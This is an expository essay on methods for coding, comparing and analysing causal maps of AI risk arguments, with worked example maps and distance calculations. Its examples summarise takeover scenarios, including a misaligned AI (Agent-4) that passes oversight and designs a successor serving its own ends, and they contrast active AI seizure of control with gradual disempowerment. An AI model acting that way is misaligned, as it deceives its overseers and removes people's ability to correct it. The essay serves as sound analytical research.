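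Nadkarni and Nah build the map from open-ended interviews, then give the experts a structured questionnaire about pairs of concepts from it. This order makes sense for AI risk because the camps don't share a vocabulary, though somebody still has to decide which concepts from different camps are the same.

### Coding documents

Most threat models are already in writing, so a mapper may start from the text. Nadkarni and Nah describe a procedure based on Axelrod's. The coder marks every statement that contains a causal connective, such as "because" or "therefore", and splits it into a cause and an effect. The coder then groups phrases that mean the same thing under one standard concept and joins links that share a concept. A simple program can search for connectives, but it misses sentences that imply a cause without using one. Grouping the phrases takes more judgment. Nadkarni and Nah advise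 consulting the experts closely at this stage, which someone coding a published essay can do only if its authors are willing.

They also warn of three errors that can remain after careful coding. A link may be missing from the map only because the author did not state it. Unusual wording may lead the coder to draw an arrow backwards. An author who writes that one thing causes another may mean a direct influence or a long chain of causes.

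One check is to have two people code the same text independently, but simple percentages of agreement are misleading. Suppose two coders use a list of six concepts, which allows 30 possible links, and each draws three links, with none in common. They still agree about the 24 links that neither drew, so their agreement is 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is -0.11 here, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

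A high kappa can also come from an easy task. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, report a kappa of 0.987, but their annotators were copying the links in published diagrams, which takes far less interpretation than coding an essay. Approval of a finished coding by a second person, such as the students in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study, doesn't show much either, because another coder might have extracted a different but equally acceptable set of chains. A better test is to have coders work independently and to report their agreement on concepts, directions and signs separately, since two coders may find the same sentences and still disagree about what belongs under "oversight".

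### Extraction by language model

Language models make it practical to code hundreds of documents. *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale* (Powell, 2025) describes a system in which an AI interviewer also gathers the accounts.

Powell and Cabral (2025), in *AI-assisted causal mapping*, tested how well a model does the coding. According to a summary from Causal Map (2025), whose software they used, GPT-4 coded 163 statements, about 15 pages, from an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. Human raters judged whether each link connected the right concepts, expressed a causal claim, was not hypothetical and pointed in the right direction. Without a list of concepts, the model produced 180 links, of which 84% met all four criteria. With part of the list that human coders had used, it produced 172 links, of which 87% met all four.

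These are good results for single links, but conclusions usually depend on chains. If errors were independent, a chain of three links would have about a 59% chance (0.84³) of being fully correct. The sample was small, the rating was informal and the material was relatively easy. Powell and Cabral did not ask the model how strong each link was, and a link's sign was only implicit in labels such as "employment" and "unemployment".

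Powell and Cabral also told the model to ignore hypothetical statements. This makes sense when people describe how a programme changed their lives, but it would remove most of a threat model, which is about events that have not happened. A system built to extract maps of AI risk arguments, such as AMTAIR, has to keep those statements, so the accuracy that Powell and Cabral found may not carry over.

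Their percentages measure precision, the share of a model's links that are right. Saklad and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the correct links that a model finds. They collected 292 academic papers, each with one main causal diagram, and asked ten models to reconstruct the diagrams from the text alone. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a link precision of 0.853, with a link counted as valid if either the diagram or the text supported it, and a recall of 0.305. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.535. When models found the right link, they seldom reversed its arrow. They did about half as well on the papers that mentioned the fewest of the diagram's concepts as on those that mentioned the most. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

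A model can read a paper carefully and still have low recall. About 12% of the concepts in the diagrams never appeared in the text, and a paper usually contains many causal claims that its authors did not draw. Between 85% and 90% of the models' links had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the authors' diagrams. A map can therefore follow an essay closely and still be quite different from the one its author would draw. Models do much better on texts constructed for testing, where the intended links are known and clearly stated. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored above 0.85 on such texts, but essays on AI risk are more like the academic papers.

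Scores like these usually treat each link as right or wrong, which overlooks partly correct links. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) illustrates this with a report that fishermen had seen large numbers of blue mussels on wind turbine structures. The correct link is that turbine structures increase mussels. A model may find both concepts but reverse the arrow or give the link a minus sign, and a right-or-wrong score would count either error the same as an invented link. But if the mapper then calculates path effects, a wrong sign can do more damage than a missing link, because it reverses the apparent effect of every chain that includes that link.

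Kosko's group, which works on fuzzy cognitive maps, does try to extract signs and weights. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) instruct a model in three steps. It lists the nouns in a text, keeps those that can rise or fall and that have causes or effects among the others, and then checks every pair for evidence of a link. It takes each link's sign and weight from the verb and quotes the text in support. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 concepts in an essay about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, and GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map had 24 concepts, so only 11 appeared in both models' maps.

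Panda and colleagues compared the model's map of a single paragraph of the essay with one made by a person. The model's map had five concepts and six links, and the person's had four concepts and five links. When run, both settled into the same repeating two-step cycle on the concepts they shared. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since there was only one human map and quite different sets of links can produce the same cycle. One of the quoted links also has the wrong sign. According to the source sentence, ChatGPT's lack of citations makes it difficult to tell truth from misinformation, so the link from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" should be a plus, but the model drew a minus.

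An earlier experiment shows how easily signs can flip. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025) had Gemini turn a map of the causes of depression into text and then rebuild the map from the text. The original had 14 concepts and 180 links, all plus. From a stiff description that spelled out the links, the model recovered 178. After it rewrote the description to sound natural, it recovered only 89, and 27 of those were minus links because three concepts had turned into their opposites. "Loss of appetite", for example, had become "appetite". Recording a contrast beside each concept would have made these flips easy to spot.

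Most of the strong links remained after the rewriting. Published essays are also in natural prose, so their authors have probably left out many of the weaker links in their own thinking. A human or machine coder can hope to recover an essay's main argument but should not take a missing weak link as evidence that the author rejects it.

### Three example maps

The three maps below are simplified examples, coded from the essays with a fixed list of six concepts. The essays' authors have not endorsed them. Each concept has a letter and a contrast:

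- R: competition between developers rather than coordination
- S: fast rather than slow deployment of AI
- O: effective rather than nominal oversight
- M: misalignment that stays undetected rather than misalignment that overseers find
- D: institutions that depend on AI rather than institutions that could manage without it
- L: lasting loss of human control rather than control that people keep or can regain

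The takeover map is based on *AI 2027*, the disempowerment map on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the normal-technology map on *AI as Normal Technology*. All the weights are guesses.

| Map | Link | Weight | Support in the essay | What had to be guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | S → O | -0.6 | With a rival two months behind, a committee keeps using Agent-4 despite signs of misalignment | That speed weakens oversight in general, and not just in this one decision |
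| Takeover | O → M | -0.8 | Training cannot separate honest answers from ones that merely look honest | That better oversight would have revealed the problem |
| Takeover | M → L | +0.9 | Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own ends, and humans lose control | How often this would happen outside the story |
| Disempowerment | R → S | +0.8 | Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that do not | That competition between developers has the same effect |
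| Disempowerment | S → D | +0.9 | AI replaces human work, and states come to live on taxes from AI profits | That speed matters, since slow replacement could create the same dependence |
| Disempowerment | D → L | +0.7 | A state that does not need its citizens' work has little reason to heed them | How well people could resist |
| Normal technology | R → S | +0.4 | Products, skills, organisations and laws take decades to adapt | That competition shortens this, and by how much |
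| Normal technology | S → O | +0.6 | Organisations trust a system with serious decisions after it has proved reliable in lesser ones | That faster deployment teaches overseers more |
| Normal technology | O → L | -0.7 | Organisations can audit and monitor AI systems and limit their access | How much protection imperfect oversight gives |

To read the takeover map back, one would say that faster deployment weakens oversight, which leaves more misalignment undetected, and that undetected misalignment leads to a lasting loss of control. Faster deployment therefore makes that loss more likely in this map. It also makes the loss more likely in the disempowerment map, through dependence on AI, but less likely in the normal-technology map.

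Each map has three of 30 possible links. A blank among the other 27 does not always mean that the authors see no influence, because the maps omit some links to keep the example small. The takeover map has no link from competition to deployment, although the race with China drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*. The disempowerment map leaves out the reinforcing loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Treating these omissions as disagreements would mean comparing the mapper's choices rather than the authors' beliefs.

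The fixed list also puts different ideas under one label. "Deployment" in the takeover map mostly means OpenBrain using its own models for AI research. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how much human work AI replaces across society, and the speed of the change is secondary. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the spread of AI products through ordinary organisations. The label for M also fits poorly, because the misalignment in *AI 2027* does not go entirely undetected. "Uncorrected misalignment" would be closer to the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues might well suggest something like it if a mapper showed them the map.

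The S → O link in the normal-technology map most needs checking, because its plus sign is debatable and makes the two accounts appear to contradict each other directly: the same link has a minus sign in the takeover map. Narayanan and Kapoor describe organisations learning from experience with AI, but faster deployment gives overseers more experience and less time to learn from it. They also expect people to keep control partly because adoption is slow, so another coder could reasonably give the link a minus sign, which would remove the contradiction. In an interview, a mapper could ask Narayanan and Kapoor whether oversight would get better or worse if organisations adopted AI twice as fast.

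## Matching concepts and measuring how far maps differ

The three example maps share a list of concepts only because one coder imposed it. People who map their views separately choose their own words, so one map may contain "rushed releases" and another "careful rollout". A program that compares labels will find nothing in common, even if both people think haste weakens oversight. Someone has to translate the maps into one vocabulary before measuring how far they differ, and how they translate them can affect the result as much as the distance formula does.

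### Putting maps on one vocabulary

The mapper first pools the concepts from all the maps, each with its contrast and a few of the person's own words, and then decides which entries mean the same thing. *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps* (Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2012) gives an example from interviews with ten employees of a Dutch inspection authority formed by a merger. Some employees said the merger had reduced their responsibility, and others said it had increased control. The researchers checked and found that both groups meant the same change. One concept could then stand for both, as long as the links to and from the other changed sign.

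Septer and colleagues kept the seven consequences of the merger that at least five interviewees had mentioned and dropped the rest, none of which had come up in more than two interviews. This gave them a manageable questionnaire, but in a study of AI risk the same rule could remove an entire threat model. If only two of ten interviewees worried about institutions becoming dependent on AI, the rule would remove their central concept before anyone compared the maps.

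Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, classify the possible relations between two experts' vocabularies as follows:

| | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

Conflict, where experts use the same term for different concepts, is the easiest to miss because it looks like consensus. Shaw and Gaines test for it by having experts exchange rating scales. Two experts choose a set of cases together, and each rates the cases on their own scales. Each then rates the same cases on the other's scales, without seeing the other's ratings. Large differences suggest that the experts use the words differently or disagree about the cases, and they can find out which by talking. For AI risk, the cases could be short scenarios, and the experts could rate how far each one counts as a loss of control.

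The mapper also has to choose a level of detail. "Oversight" could be one concept or be split into audits by developers and inspections by regulators. Broad concepts can hide disagreements, while narrow ones leave people with few concepts in common. Splitting a concept also changes how many links each concept has, and so which concepts look central.

Finally, the interviewees should check the result. For *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray, 2021), 33 people involved in the western Baltic cod fishery drew maps in their own words. The researchers then replaced different words for the same thing with a single term and sent the maps back for validation. This can reveal a label that misrepresents someone's view, but it is less likely to reveal a false match between two people if each sees only their own map. For example,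 two people who mean different things by "loss of control" will probably both approve the phrase.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), describes loss of control as an outcome in which nobody controls the AI systems in question and there is no clear way to regain control. It does not specify how that outcome comes about. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the early literature mostly treated control as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control more gradually, through many small decisions that each save time or money.

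The accounts differ in more than speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The takeover in *AI 2027* is active, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly passive and gradual.

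The example maps use one concept, L, for both, so the takeover and disempowerment maps appear to show faster deployment making the same outcome more likely. This agreement is partly false, and it might lead an official to conclude that one policy would deal with both dangers. A test that exposed deceptive models would break the chain through undetected misalignment but not the chain through institutional dependence. The single label also makes the O → L link in the normal-technology map ambiguous. Audits and limits on access are a plausible defence against a system that tries to seize power, but they may do little to stop a company from handing more decisions to a system that passes every audit.

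If the mapper instead splits L into "AI systems seize control" and "people gradually give up control", the split creates a false difference. The takeover and disempowerment maps then have no outcome in common and seem to be about different subjects, although both essays end in a lasting loss of human control.

A better solution is to keep both concepts and link each to a broader one, such as "people cannot regain control", so that the maps show two routes to one outcome. The mapper still has to decide how serious a loss of control must be to count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. Concept L covers only lasting losses. If one interviewee is thinking of minor losses and another of permanent ones, they may give a link to L very different weights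 even though they expect the same events.

### Adding up the differences

Once the maps share a vocabulary, the mapper can write each one as a matrix with a row and a column for every concept. The cell in row i and column j contains the sign or weight of the link from concept i to concept j, or zero if there is no link. Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed measures for comparing such maps between people, or for tracking how one person's beliefs change. The basic calculation adds up the differences between corresponding cells:

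D(A, B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ|

If the maps record only signs, a link that appears in one map adds 1, and a link with opposite signs in the two maps adds 2. A concept that one person never mentioned gets a row and a column of zeros, exactly as if the person had considered it and rejected every link. Summing over all 30 ordered pairs of concepts in the example gives these distances:

| Pair of maps | Links in only one map | Links with opposite signs | Distance using signs | Distance using weights |
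|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and disempowerment | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Takeover and normal technology | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Disempowerment and normal technology | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.3 |

Both pairs of maps score six, but they differ in different ways. The takeover and disempowerment maps share no links, yet one person could consistently believe both. The takeover and normal-technology maps contradict each other on S → O, the effect of faster deployment on oversight. The formula counts this contradiction the same as two omissions.

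Using weights breaks the tie, but the two maps that contradict each other come out as the closer pair, mainly because the normal-technology map has smaller weights. The result also depends on the coder. If another coder gave S → O a minus sign in the normal-technology map, the sign-based distance between the two maps would fall from 6 to 4.

The two closest maps are disempowerment and normal technology, which share the link from competition to deployment. But faster deployment makes a lasting loss of control more likely in the first and less likely in the second. The takeover and disempowerment maps are as far apart as two three-link maps can be, yet faster deployment is dangerous in both. Septer and colleagues criticise distance measures because people whose maps differ greatly in complexity may have the same attitude to a policy, while a disagreement about one central link can put people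 with otherwise identical maps on opposite sides.

### Concepts that only one person mentioned

Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, refined the measure into a distance ratio, which runs from 0 for identical maps to 1 for the greatest possible difference. The researcher can choose how to treat a concept that only one map contains. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, give the full formula. For maps that record only signs and have no links from a concept to itself, it simplifies to:

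DR(A, B) = total difference ÷ [n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1)]

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of concepts in the two maps. If both maps contain both ends of a link, the difference is calculated as before. For links to or from a concept that only one map contains, the researcher chooses a value of γ:

- With γ = 0, these links are left out, and n_A and n_B count only the shared concepts.
- With γ = 1, each such link that the person drew adds 1.
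- With γ = 2, each such link that the person could have drawn adds 1, even if they did not draw it.

Each example map uses four of the six concepts. Treating the other two as never mentioned gives these ratios:

| Pair of maps | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover and disempowerment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Takeover and normal technology | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Disempowerment and normal technology | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

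With γ = 0, the takeover and disempowerment maps come out as identical, because the only concepts they share are deployment and loss of control, and neither map links those two directly. With γ = 2, they are the most distant pair. If we instead assume that every author considered all six concepts and rejected every link they did not draw, the ratio for this pair is 6/60, or 0.10. The maps would then seem 90% alike despite sharing no links, because the formula counts links missing from both as agreement.

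The full formula also has an optional penalty for opposite signs. A penalty of 1 would raise the total difference between the takeover and normal-technology maps from 6 to 7, making it the largest of the three. That seems reasonable if contradictions matter more than omissions, but nothing in the maps determines how large the penalty should be.

Schaffernicht and Groesser applied the ratio to two textbook diagrams of how a company can limit its own growth by investing too little in capacity. One has 8 variables and 11 links, and the other has 13 variables and 17 links. The diagrams share six variables but only three links. Schaffernicht and Groesser reported a distance of 10.84%. The formula above gives about 7% for γ = 0, 10% for γ = 1 and 74% for γ = 2. The γ = 1 result differs slightly from theirs because they divided by 203 instead of 212.

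Both diagrams contain the same four main feedback loops with the same signs, but one is more detailed. Its chain from revenue through the sales budget and hiring to the sales force corresponds roughly to a single variable, "growing action", in the other. Much of the measured distance therefore comes from this difference in detail. Deleting one link, however, could remove a whole loop and hardly change the ratio.

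The same thing happens with the improved treatment of "loss of control". If the mapper inserts "AI systems seize control" before the final outcome in the takeover map, and "people gradually give up control" before it in the disempowerment map, each map gains a link. The distance between the maps rises from 6 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind.

### The measure used with fisheries stakeholders

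Aminpour and colleagues wanted to know whether people in the same line of work had similar maps. They gave all the maps the same set of concepts by adding any that a person had not mentioned, without links, and then calculated two distances. The first is the Jaccard distance:

d_J = 1 − (number of links in both maps ÷ number of links in at least one map)

The Jaccard distance ignores links that both maps lack, so two maps with no links in common get the maximum distance of 1. If only one person draws a link, the distance is the same whether the other person rejected it or never thought of it. The measure also ignores signs. The takeover and normal-technology maps share one link out of five, S → O, which gives a distance of 0.8. That link counts as a match even though the two maps give it opposite signs.

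The second distance compares the overall shapes of the maps. It treats links as running both ways and uses their weights to calculate a set of numbers, called eigenvalues, that summarise how a network fits together. With λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ as the i-th largest eigenvalues of the two maps, the distance is:

d_s = √Σᵢ(λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

The sum covers only as many of the largest eigenvalues as are needed to make up at least 90% of their total. Eigenvalues do not depend on which concept is where. All three example maps are chains of three links, so they are nearly the same on this measure, with no two more than about 0.03 apart if one ignores the signs of the weights. Aminpour and colleagues combine the two distances, apparently as CD = φ × d_s ÷ (1 − d_J), where φ scales the result to between 0 and 1. This combined distance is undefined for two maps with no links in common, such as the takeover and disempowerment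 maps.

The measure makes more sense for larger maps that overlap. The participants were fishers, tourism representatives, members of non-governmental organisations, managers and policymakers, and scientists. In all five groups, people's maps were on average further from those of other groups than from each other, and the difference was statistically significant for three groups. This suggests that people's roles are related to how they think the fishery works. However, the statistical tests treated the distances as independent, even though each of the 33 maps appears in 32 of the 528 pairs. This probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Aminpour and colleagues also warn that small changes to a map can greatly alter its eigenvalues, so they advise researchers to add and remove concepts and links at random to see how much the results change.

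How researchers collect the maps may also affect the differences they find. Stier and colleagues (2017) found that differences between experts' maps of a marine food web did not follow their type of expertise. Aminpour and colleagues suspect that the fixed list of concepts in that study hid real differences. Markóczy and Goldberg, however, argue that comparing maps systematically requires eliciting them systematically.

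### Comparing two groups by theme

Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions*, took a less mathematical approach to show the people whose views they had mapped what other groups were paying attention to. They worked in Thamesmead, a deprived part of south-east London where a housing association was planning a major regeneration. After ten interviews, they held a workshop at which 12 people from local organisations agreed on the question of how to maintain and improve the area's buildings, green spaces and waterways over the long term.

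Separate groups then drew causal loop diagrams, which are cause maps that emphasise feedback. The paper compares two of the four diagrams. Four people from local government, a water company, an environmental organisation and the Environment Agency built the first in person in six hours. Four housing association employees built the second online, because of the pandemic, in three two-hour sessions. Each diagram had roughly 100 variables, with 246 links in the first and 220 in the second.

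Three researchers independently assigned each variable to a theme and then discussed their choices until they agreed. They came from different disciplines and had divided some subjects more finely than others. They settled on 12 broad themes, some with narrower themes inside them, and coloured the diagrams by theme.

Socio-economic matters were the largest theme in both diagrams. The housing group had 23 variables about governance, while the environment group had only one, "funding". The environment group had 14 about water management, and the housing group had one. Surprisingly, only the environment group mentioned housing affordability. The groups also differed within themes they shared. On climate change, the housing group focused on reducing and storing carbon emissions, and the environment group on the effects of climate change on nature. Both groups had similar variables for residents'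 participation but linked them differently. Only the environment group noticed that more visitors could harm the biodiversity that attracts them.

At a final workshop, 12 participants discussed these results and agreed that the next model should focus on how people use the area's spaces. Pluchinotta and colleagues consider this a success, but they had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the diagrams contributed to the agreement.

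The number of variables a group lists under a theme is better evidence of what it paid attention to than of what it believes. The environment group may have said little about governance because none of its four participants managed housing, not because they thought governance unimportant. Pluchinotta and colleagues acknowledge that comparing themes does not compare feedback loops, and that they did not investigate where the differences came from. Still, telling participants that another group's map has a loop about visitors and biodiversity gives them something to discuss, which telling them that the two maps are 0.3 apart would not.

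### What a distance can and cannot express

Distances are most useful for questions about whole maps, such as whether an expert's map changed after a workshop, or whether AI safety researchers' maps resemble one another more than they resemble sceptics' maps. Every comparison has to use the same vocabulary, level of detail and treatment of missing concepts. It also makes sense to repeat the calculation with other reasonable settings to see whether the ranking changes.

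But a robust ranking can still be irrelevant to a decision. In the example, the disempowerment and normal technology accounts are the closest pair, or tied for closest, on every measure above, yet they differ on whether faster deployment is dangerous. A distance that only adds up differences between links cannot capture this, because the conclusion depends on how the links combine. A distance also cannot show whether a link is missing because someone rejected it or forgot it, or whether two people mean the same thing by a label.

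Statisticians who test methods for discovering causal graphs from data also need to measure how far graphs differ. *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2024) describes the structural Hamming distance, which counts the links that differ between two graphs, as useful for assessing individual links. *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (Li and Kilbertus, 2025) instead compares graphs by what they imply for estimating causes and effects. This measure is for graphs without loops and would not transfer directly to maps of beliefs, but threat models could similarly be compared by whether they lead to the same answer to a policy question.

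*Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems* describes a workshop process in which researchers identify the differences between individual maps, then have participants resolve or confirm them. A workshop on the takeover and normal-technology maps could start with their contradiction on S → O.

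## Finding the links on which conclusions depend

Two maps can differ in dozens of places that don't affect a decision. Practitioners look for the differences that matter by examining how the concepts in a map connect, or by calculating what the links jointly imply. Colin Eden's *Analyzing cognitive maps to help structure issues or problems* (2004) discusses what various analyses imply for an operational researcher helping a client with a "messy" problem. Software helps when maps are too large to read by eye. In *Cognitive mapping expert views for policy analysis in the public sector* (2004), Eden and Ackermann used a program called Decision Explorer to compare and analyse many experts' views on a major policy issue for the prison department of the UK Home Office.

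### Reading the shape of a map

The three example maps are small enough to analyse by hand. Their concepts are competition between developers (R), fast deployment (S), effective oversight (O), undetected misalignment (M), institutions' dependence on AI (D) and lasting loss of human control (L). If we pool the maps and ignore signs and weights for now, we get seven links: R → S, S → O, S → D, O → M, O → L, M → L and D → L.

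An end is a concept with no links out of it, and a starting point is one with no links into it. Here L is the only end and R the only starting point. Ends are usually things people care about, so an end that nobody would value or fear for its own sake suggests that the interviewer stopped asking "Why does that matter?" too soon. Starting points are either things someone could change or circumstances the person takes as given. In the takeover map on its own, deployment speed is a starting point only because the coder left out the race with China.

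Feedback loops need checking first, because one arrow drawn backwards can create a loop that nobody believes in. A genuine reinforcing loop can make a small influence large. Suppose the disempowerment map had a link from L to D with a weight of 0.5, because people who have lost control cannot make institutions less dependent on AI. Without this link, the effect of S on L is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With it, each trip round the loop adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 times the previous amount, so the total is 0.63 + 0.22 + 0.08 + ..., or about 0.97. If the weights round the loop multiplied to 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

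Clusters are sets of concepts with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the map. They help a group divide a large problem into issues it can discuss one at a time. In the pooled map, oversight and undetected misalignment are in one cluster, and dependence on AI is separate from them. The group could reasonably discuss these two issues in separate meetings, but their separation on the map is weak evidence that they are independent. Officials who rely on an AI system for their own work may well oversee it less strictly, but the coder did not include that link.

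Practitioners also look for options that serve several goals at once. Suppose the mapper splits L into "AI systems seize control" and "people gradually give up control". Chains run from deployment speed to both outcomes, whereas better tests for hidden misalignment would affect only the first. Slowing deployment therefore looks more valuable, provided the signs of the links imply that it would make both outcomes less likely. The existence of the chains doesn't establish this, so someone who thinks slow deployment would leave overseers inexperienced could accept every arrow and still oppose the policy.

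### Why centrality depends on wording

The simplest measure of a concept's centrality is its number of links. In the pooled map, S, O and L have three each. The count depends on how finely the mapper divided the subject, so the most connected concept may not be the most important.

Kulveit and colleagues write about economies, cultures and states, so another coder might have split D into economic, cultural and political dependence, each with a link from S and a link to L. Deployment speed (S) would then have five links and oversight (O) would still have three, although nobody's beliefs had changed. A broader measure also gives half a point for each concept two steps away and a third of a point for each concept three steps away. On that measure, S and O tie on 4 points before the split, and S leads by 6 to 5 after it.

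Centrality is better evidence of how much a person said about a factor, or how many questions the interviewer asked about it, than of which factor has the most influence. For example, competition has only one link in the pooled map, but its path effect on loss of control in the disempowerment map is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504.

Splitting a concept can distort path effects too. If the coder copied the weights of 0.9 and 0.7 onto the chains through all three kinds of dependence, the total effect of S on L would rise from 0.63 to 1.89. To keep the original meaning, the coder would have to divide the influence among the three chains.

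### Testing each link

To find a crux, one first needs a question, such as whether faster deployment makes a lasting loss of control more likely. The next step is to calculate the path effect from S to L, adding the effects if there are several chains. One can then change a link and see whether the answer changes. Here is what happens when S → O changes sign:

| Map | Calculation | Effect of S on L | Effect with S → O reversed |
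|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | -0.6 × -0.8 × 0.9 | +0.432 | -0.432 |
| Disempowerment | 0.9 × 0.7 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| Normal technology | 0.6 × -0.7 | -0.42 | +0.42 |

The holder of the normal-technology map thinks that faster deployment makes a loss of control less likely. If they came to believe that speed weakens oversight, they would have to conclude that faster deployment makes it more likely. The link from speed to oversight (S → O) is therefore a crux for them and for the holder of the takeover map. The disempowerment map doesn't contain this link, so its holder can ignore the argument about whether speed weakens oversight.

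To identify a crux, the mapper has to judge which changes of mind are plausible, preferably by asking the person. Arithmetic alone is not enough, because reversing any link in a single chain reverses the result. O → L therefore passes the same test in the normal-technology map, but hardly anyone believes that effective oversight makes a permanent loss of control more likely. People do disagree about whether rapid deployment helps overseers learn or overwhelms them.

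Removing a link can matter as much as reversing it. For someone who holds the disempowerment map, the most likely crux about slowing deployment is the link S → D. If institutions would become just as dependent on AI under slow deployment, its weight falls to zero and slowing down achieves nothing. This person might still be as worried as before about losing control, since the link is a crux only for the policy.

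A crux can also be a link missing from a person's map, in which case testing only the links they drew won't find it. A forum post, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests taking the structure of someone else's model and putting one's own probabilities on it. The same method works with weights. Suppose the holder of the normal-technology map adds the chain through dependence and accepts the weight of 0.9 for S → D. The new chain outweighs the old one if D → L is above 0.42 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.47. This person's second crux is then how much institutional dependence threatens human control.

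The calculation may also expose mistakes in the map. In the normal-technology map, the effect of competition on loss of control is 0.4 × 0.6 × -0.7 = -0.168, implying that more competition between developers makes a lasting loss of control less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that, or might equally say it was never their view. A mapper should ask about such an implication before relying on the map.

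### What the crux means for slowing deployment

Suppose an official has these three maps and a proposal to slow deployment. If faster deployment weakens oversight, all three maps support the proposal. If it strengthens oversight, the takeover and normal-technology maps count against the proposal, but the disempowerment map still supports it. Evidence on this link could therefore bring the takeover and normal-technology camps together whatever it showed, but the disempowerment camp would join them only if faster deployment weakened oversight. To test the link, the official might compare organisations that adopted the same AI system at different speeds and see how many of its errors their staff caught.

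The official could also look for a policy that does not depend on the crux. Strengthening oversight directly has an effect on L of -0.8 × 0.9 = -0.72 in the takeover map and -0.7 in the normal-technology map, so people who disagree about speed could still agree to support it. It has no effect in the disempowerment map, though that blank may be an omission.

These conclusions do not depend on the guessed weights, because the sign of a single chain depends only on the signs of its links. When two chains have opposite signs, the sign of the total effect depends on the weights. If the holder of the disempowerment map also accepted the normal-technology chain, the total effect of faster deployment would be 0.63 - 0.42 = +0.21, and slowing down would still look wise. Had the coder guessed 0.4 instead of 0.7 for D → L, the total would be 0.36 - 0.42 = -0.06. A mapper who finds a result this fragile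 should report that the map does not settle the question. Mappers should run this test on each person's own map, because merging maps can change path effects in misleading ways.

### Running a fuzzy cognitive map

Adding up chains by hand becomes impractical in a large map with loops, so practitioners often run it as a fuzzy cognitive map. Besides the version in which concepts are either on or off, there is one in which each concept has a value between 0 and 1. Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2023), in *How to Combine Models?*, give the rule for updating it:

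Vⱼ(t + 1) = f(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ Vᵢ(t))

Vᵢ(t) is the value of concept i at step t, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from i to j. To find a concept's next value, one multiplies the value of each of its causes by the weight of the link, adds up the results, and uses the function f to squash the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A variant also adds the concept's previous value to the sum. One updates all the concepts together and repeats this until their values hardly change.

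A common choice for f is the logistic function, f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-cx)), where c sets how steep the curve is. Take the takeover map with c = 1 and deployment held at 1, meaning fast. Oversight settles at f(-0.6) = 0.354, undetected misalignment at f(-0.8 × 0.354) = 0.430, and loss of control at f(0.9 × 0.430) = 0.595. The table shows where loss of control settles in each map when deployment is slow (0) or fast (1), for two values of c:

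| Map | Slow, c = 1 | Fast, c = 1 | Slow, c = 5 | Fast, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.589 | 0.595 | 0.631 | 0.885 |
| Disempowerment | 0.587 | 0.622 | 0.852 | 0.970 |
| Normal technology | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.148 | 0.034 |

As before, faster deployment raises loss of control in the takeover and disempowerment maps and lowers it in the normal-technology map. The numbers themselves mean very little. For example, 0.589 is not a 59% chance of losing control under slow deployment, because with this function a concept that nothing acts on settles at 0.5. The relative size of the effects is also unreliable, because it depends on c, which the modeller chooses and which doesn't represent anyone's view of AI. Speed matters more in the disempowerment map when c = 1, but more in the takeover map when c = 5.

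The output doesn't show when effects would occur. Every link takes one step, although a rushed release might weaken oversight within weeks and institutions might take decades to become dependent on AI. Schuerkamp and colleagues stress that the steps do not represent time. In their example, a simulation of cuts to a city's education funding indicated that severe cuts would eventually damage the city's social fabric, but not when or by what percentage.

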